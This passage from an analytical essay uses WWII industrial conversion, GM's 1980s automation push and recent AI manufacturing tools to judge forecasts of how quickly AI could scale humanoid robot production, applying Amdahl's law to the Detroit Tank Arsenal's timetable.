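| Denain and Rivière, plausible range for humanoids | 25- to 50-fold in 3 years | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Todd, and Kokotajlo without superintelligence | 100,000-fold in 5 years | 10 |
| Kokotajlo with superintelligence | 100,000-fold in about 1 year | 100,000 |

Growth of three- or fourfold a year for a few years has good wartime precedents. Tenfold growth in a year has one possible precedent, the first year of tank production. None of these products sustained such growth for five years.

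### Is the war a fair comparison?

The famous wartime plants are mostly successes, and production sped up in all six of Denain and Rivière's cases, but it does not always speed up. RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. But manufacturers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative by the middle of 2026. Leaving out cases like this one makes the forecasts overestimate how quickly production will grow.

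Kokotajlo and Lifland would reply that superintelligence should be compared with the best managers, so the successes are the right cases to use. That argument accounts for failures caused by poor management, but even an excellent manager may still have to wait for a forge or a gearbox. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. They also looked at more distant cases, including satellites and the surges in demand during the pandemic.

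Labour was also easier to find in 1940, when many Americans were still out of work after the Depression, and airframe makers could expand their workforce about sixteenfold in three years. An industry hiring from a fully employed population would probably grow more slowly, which is another reason the forecasts are too fast. Based on battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière think making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. RoboFab planned 500 staff for its 70,000 square feet, and at that density the same output would need almost 800,000 workers, but Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need fewer workers per square foot.

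Forecasters who expect AI to direct industry think it would free plenty of workers. Shulman points out that most people in rich countries do little physical work, even in factories, and could do manual work with an AI instructing them through a headset. In *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the economic zones for very high pay. This argument holds if AI replaces office workers before robots replace manual ones. It does not apply to forecasts in which people still run industry, such as Todd's five years or Kokotajlo's first guess.

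The wartime programmes' multipliers look large because output started very low. Humanoid production also starts small, so the comparison is fair for the first few years, but it becomes too optimistic once output is in the millions. Comparing growth before and after a shock, as Denain and Rivière do, removes part of this bias but may add an opposite one. American rearmament was already under way in 1940, so if the "before" period for tanks includes that year, it contains some of the shock and the comparison understates the acceleration.

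Detroit planned to do most of its defence work in new facilities, even though it already had buildings, workers and many of the machines. This weakens the argument, open to those who expect car factories to convert, that forecasts of robot production should start from the industry's 90 million cars a year because the same resources exist today.

Finally, the wartime government could ban car production, ration steel and tell factories whose orders to fill first. Without those powers, robot makers would have to outbid everyone else for reducers and factory space, which suggests that the forecasts are too fast for a peacetime economy. The forecasters expect AI companies' wealth and competition between countries to make up for the lack of those powers. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could afford to buy factories.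 He also expects governments to help because they would fear falling behind China. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that a country such as the United Arab Emirates could gain so much by permitting construction that stricter countries would feel pressure to follow.

The government also forced carmakers to convert only after a long delay, during which they preferred their profitable civilian business. If robots were as profitable as Todd expects, carmakers would have a strong reason to convert without being told to. A forecast that counts from May 1940 includes the wartime delay, so in this respect it may overestimate how long conversion would take.

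## Which wartime delays AI could shorten

Forecasters who expect AI-directed industry to beat the wartime record mostly assume that AI would think and coordinate faster than people. This would speed up work such as estimating needs, designing parts, planning operations, programming machines and tracking deliveries. But machining a die, curing concrete, shipping a lathe and running an engine on a test stand take about as long whoever plans them. AI can shorten this physical work mainly by eliminating some steps or running more of them at once.

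Some wartime delays were deliberate and did not come from the time needed for thinking or physical work. For example, a car company that put off a military contract to protect its sales had usually already thought the decision through.

### Decisions and buildings

The delayed decisions of 1940 and 1941 involved no physical work, so AI could in principle eliminate that kind of delay. Officials spent months asking the armed services what they needed, and an AI system with access to the services' plans could have produced estimates and revised them daily. But decisions also came late because car companies wanted to keep selling cars and officials feared unemployment. Better analysis might have shown each side the consequences of waiting without changing its interests. The claim that AI would speed up such decisions has not yet been tested.

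The best evidence for buildings comes from comparing countries. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory could take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If both factories need about the same physical work, at least 15 of the Western factory's 24 months are spent on other things, such as permits, negotiations and waiting for contractors. AI could plausibly shorten some of that. However, larger crews and longer working hours in China probably explain part of the gap, and the Chinese factory still takes at least six months.

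Software has already replaced some physical tests in existing factories. Before a carmaker launches a new model, it has to check that the body will pass through the production line without hitting anything. At BMW, workers used to guide a real body along the line by hand, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the tanks in the paint shop. BMW Group says that simulation has cut this one check from almost four weeks to three days. Assembly Magazine reports that BMW's virtual planning as a whole is projected to reduce planning costs by up to 30 per cent.

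### Machine tools and dies

Before a machinist can cut a part, somebody must choose the cutting tools, the order of the cuts and the path of each tool. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI system that makes these choices for computer-controlled milling machines. A neural network identifies the holes, slots and pockets in a digital model of the part, and conventional software drafts a standard plan. A language model then revises the plan. The software works out the tool paths, simulates the cutting and sends any errors back for correction.

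In simulation, the system left an average of 97.4 per cent of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design on 100 test parts. It took about 16 minutes a part. GPT-6 Astra, working without feedback and writing its own geometry code on a budget of $2 a part, reached 94.3 per cent. But the system reached 97.0 per cent with its language model switched off, so the language model added very little. The wartime mill that cut the ring for a tank's turret had to work to about 0.05 mm, and at that tolerance the system's score falls to 89.3 per cent. The simulation also leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and the bending of the cutter, any of which could spoil a real part. Without knowing how long a human programmer would take on the same parts, we can't calculate how much time the system would save.

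Modern production lines also need control software, which wartime lines did not. It runs on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and operate motors and valves. A team of ten engineers can take more than a year to program a mid-sized plant. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the engineering company ABB that turns written requirements into control diagrams. In 65 test cases the system got 98.6 per cent of the connections right, and the paper estimates that it could save 94 to 96 per cent of the labour, making the work about 17 to 25 times as fast. But an engineer needs only an hour or two to draft one section of a plant by hand, and extensive testing follows.

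Results from working projects are more modest. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, adapted the same 65 cases so that each program had to run inside an existing project. Their system, which tests and repairs its own code, averaged 52 out of 100 for producing the right outputs, compared with 31 for the best rival. *PLCWorld* (2026) argues that such tests should also capture how a program changes the state of the machines and workpieces, since those changes affect what the program has to do next.

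The system is also in use at the robot maker KUKA, where a typical custom automation project takes one engineer about a month to program and debug. According to internal project reports, the system cut that time by an average of 45 per cent. The reports have no comparison group, so other differences between the projects may explain some of the saving. One team finished its code in a day, just before a holiday, but had to wait until afterwards to test it at the customer's site. Engineers still lead on-site testing.

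AI has also sped up a step in designing dies for sheet metal. Before toolmakers cut a die, engineers simulate whether the sheet will stretch too thin or tear, and each simulation can take hours. In *StampFormer*, Luo, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulations of one type of car panel in steel and aluminium. It predicts thinning and strain in under a second, with an average error below 8.5 per cent when compared with conventional simulations rather than stamped metal. A designer could use such a model to reject bad shapes early, but toolmakers would still have to cut the die and try it in a press.

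In the rearmament years, companies waited six to twelve months for machine tools, mostly because toolmakers had too little capacity. These AI tools don't make lathes or presses, but they could help by suggesting substitutes or finding idle machines. They would miss some machines that companies were hoarding.

### Materials and design changes

AI should be good at allocating materials. The Production Requirements Plan of 1942 failed partly because officials could not assess the needs of about 10,000 contractors in time, and software could compare their requests in minutes. But better allocation may not raise output much, since it can only distribute metal that has already been smelted. The plan's successor, the Controlled Materials Plan, had no statistically detectable effect on munitions production, though by then shortages were already easing.

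The closest recent evidence comes from a Siemens factory in Nanjing that makes industrial controls. Railway News' *Siemens Nanjing Reports 14% Productivity Increase, 78% Lead Time Cut* uses plant data to compare lead times with 2022, and reports that customers wanted delivery in 10 days instead of 45. The time to bring a new product to market fell by a third. Siemens sells the software the factory uses. The figures also describe an established plant delivering familiar goods, so they are weak evidence of how quickly it could switch to something else.

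Engineering took only about 14 per cent of the hours Ford spent on the 372 modifications to its B-24, and retooling took the rest. If AI had done the engineering ten times as fast, the total hours would have fallen by only about 13 per cent. The split in calendar time could have been different, and AI might also have shortened some of the retooling, since toolmakers spend part of their time deciding how to make a cut. AI could save more work by finding faults in simulation before a factory makes its tools, though that would not prevent changes that respond to new enemy weapons or unexpected conditions.

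### Learning and robot training

Wartime plants improved partly because managers reorganised production when large orders arrived. An AI system could have proposed many of those changes earlier. It might also shorten workers' training by giving instructions through a headset, but this hasn't been demonstrated. Training may not delay production anyway, since Denain and Rivière think workers could train while their factory is being built.

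A company can copy what one robot has learned to other robots of the same type, which was impossible with wartime recruits. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Those demonstrations don't show how many weeks a robot would need to learn to do a new factory job reliably. Siemens and the chip company Nvidia are testing AI tools in live production at Erlangen, Germany, partly to speed up ramp-up.

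### General Motors' automated factories

General Motors hoped for a similar transformation in the 1980s. Its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted robots and computers to cut labour costs so that the company could catch up with Japanese carmakers. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from the Tuck School of Business, puts the cost of the modernisation programme at $40 billion to $45 billion.

General Motors struggled to make the machines work together. At its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots damaged each other, smashed cars and sprayed paint in the wrong places, according to the University of Texas' *Results*, an account that draws on press reports. Computers monitoring the plant produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. Faults in the computer systems kept some of the company's plants at half capacity.

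One of the projects was meant to make factories easier to change. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* describes a plan for driverless carriers to move car bodies between independent workstations. Engineers could then have changed the layout by reprogramming the carriers instead of rebuilding the line. But Smith conceded that the software had "been a problem," and the system took so long to get working that it would have delayed the new cars. General Motors went back to a conventional assembly line.

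Meanwhile, the company's most productive American factory, NUMMI, used relatively little advanced technology. It was a joint venture with Toyota in an old General Motors plant at Fremont, California. According to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, Toyota's managers simplified job categories, organised workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a fault. The plants made different cars, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that good organisation raised productivity more than robots did at the time.

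Some of the technical causes of the failure have since become less serious. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that robots at another General Motors factory, in Saginaw, could not tell car models apart. Cameras and sensors now guide robots, and engineers can give them new jobs by changing their code. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had robots that fitted the phones' home buttons, and it reprogrammed them to install microchips. AI could also read the monitoring data that overwhelmed workers at Hamtramck.

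Haste caused trouble too. The University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* concludes that General Motors automated so quickly that managers and workers had no time to master the equipment. The recent failure at the Mesquite shell factory suggests that companies can still make this mistake. The Siemens plant at Amberg has done much better, making about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. But that is about 9 per cent growth a year, by a company improving a kind of product it already knew well.

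### How much faster the whole project becomes

Suppose that thinking and coordination take up a share *f* of the critical path, and that AI makes this part *k* times faster. The physical part takes as long as before, so

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed-up for three values of *k*: the 1.8 implied by KUKA's project reports, a much more optimistic 10, and infinity, which means thinking takes no time.

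| Share of the path spent on thinking | *k* = 1.8 | *k* = 10 | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 10 |

Todd guessed that superintelligence would bring a speed-up of 2 to 10 times. With *k* at 10, a project goes twice as fast only if thinking takes up 56 per cent of the path, and ten times as fast only if the path includes no physical work.

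The Detroit Tank Arsenal has the best-documented timetable for estimating *f*, although it was a new plant rather than a converted one. The total durations below come from its recorded dates. The share of each stage spent on thinking is a guess, because nobody recorded it.

| Stage | Months | Thinking (guess) | Physical work (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to ground preparation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
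| Ground preparation to first heavy machinery | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| First heavy machinery to pilot tank | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pilot tank to first shipments | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First shipments to 300 tanks a month | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 17 | 7 | 10 |

Thinking takes up 41 per cent of the time on this path. If AI did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 10.7 months instead of 17, a speed-up of 1.6. If AI sped up thinking at the rate in KUKA's reports, the project would take about 14 months. If we add the three months between Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes and the tank contract, and count them all as thinking, thinking's share of the time, *f*, rises to 0.5 and the speed-up from tenfold faster thinking rises to 1.8.

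Other guesses would change these figures, but a fivefold speed-up like the one in *AI 2027* would be very hard to reach on this path. Even with *k* at 10, it would leave only about 1.9 months for all the physical work. Chrysler took 2.5 months just to get from the first heavy machinery to a pilot tank, and most of that was probably physical work.

### Choosing a different path

The strongest reply to this calculation is that AI could redesign the product to suit the tools and parts already available, as the designers of the Sten gun did. If AI had found Chrysler a suitable building with enough usable machines, and had designed a tank that those machines could make, Chrysler could have skipped the three months of physical work before the machinery arrived. With *k* still at 10, the project would then have taken about 7.7 months, a speed-up of 2.2 instead of 1.6.

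Better software can also sometimes replace scarce parts in robots. Denain and Rivière report that each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the devices that produce movement. If other companies adopted such hands, each robot could need three times as many of the precision gears that already limit production. But the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

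AI could also run more steps in parallel. It could prepare several designs at once, order standard machines before choosing a design, and split the work among many small factories. This would cost more, since some of the designs and machines would be useless, but a government or company in a hurry might accept the extra cost.

Robots could eventually build the factories too, and Todd expects them to work day and night. Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He uses government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each industry holds, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by reinvesting its output. With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, output would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people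 consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

Binder also argues that a few tasks AI can't do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, machines could do the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good answer to a shortage of labour, but it does not shorten a sequence of steps. Even if more workers make castings at the same time, each casting takes just as long to cool.

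An industry can grow quickly even if each factory takes a long time to build, because companies can start many at once. Overall growth can therefore be rapid even if each conversion speeds up only modestly. But Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated. During the transition, which is the part that resembles wartime conversion, he expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four, partly because the machine tools needed to make robots would be scarce at first.

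### Tests, suppliers and permission

Redesigning a product to avoid a delay also creates physical work, because somebody has to test the new design. Companies that copied proven ventilators in 2020 avoided most of this testing. Simulation can replace a physical test when engineers understand the process well, as when BMW checked that a car body would fit through its production line, but it is less reliable for wear, heat and vibration. If an AI system redesigned a part to avoid a six-month wait for a machine, testing the part's durability might take up some of the time saved.

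Upstream suppliers face the same delays as the factories they supply. A company that wants ten times as many gears needs more grinding machines, and the companies that make grinding machines need more machines too. Denain and Rivière expect shortages of robot parts to ease substantially only after the first year or so of a surge in demand. Robots could help expand supply, but only after companies had built many of them.

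Even *The industrial explosion*, which forecasts that robot numbers will double in about a year, says that construction limits the pace. Doubling them in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, roughly a 50-fold speed-up. The essay predicts that this would be very expensive and would probably require significant new technology.

Finally, governments and owners have to agree. AI can prepare a planning application overnight, but the government still has to approve it. Lee, debating Cotra, gave the need for approval as one reason to expect driverless taxis to spread slowly. Binder replies that regulation would slow automation but not stop it, because production would move to places that allowed it. He considers a delay of a few years trivial compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. This is a reasonable argument that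 industry will eventually automate, but it is much weaker support for forecasts measured in months from the arrival of that AI, because a delay of a few years could be longer than the conversion itself.

Owners may also have better uses for their factories, as Chrysler did when it kept its idle space for cars in 1940. Faster planning would not have changed that decision unless tanks had become more profitable than cars or the government had insisted.
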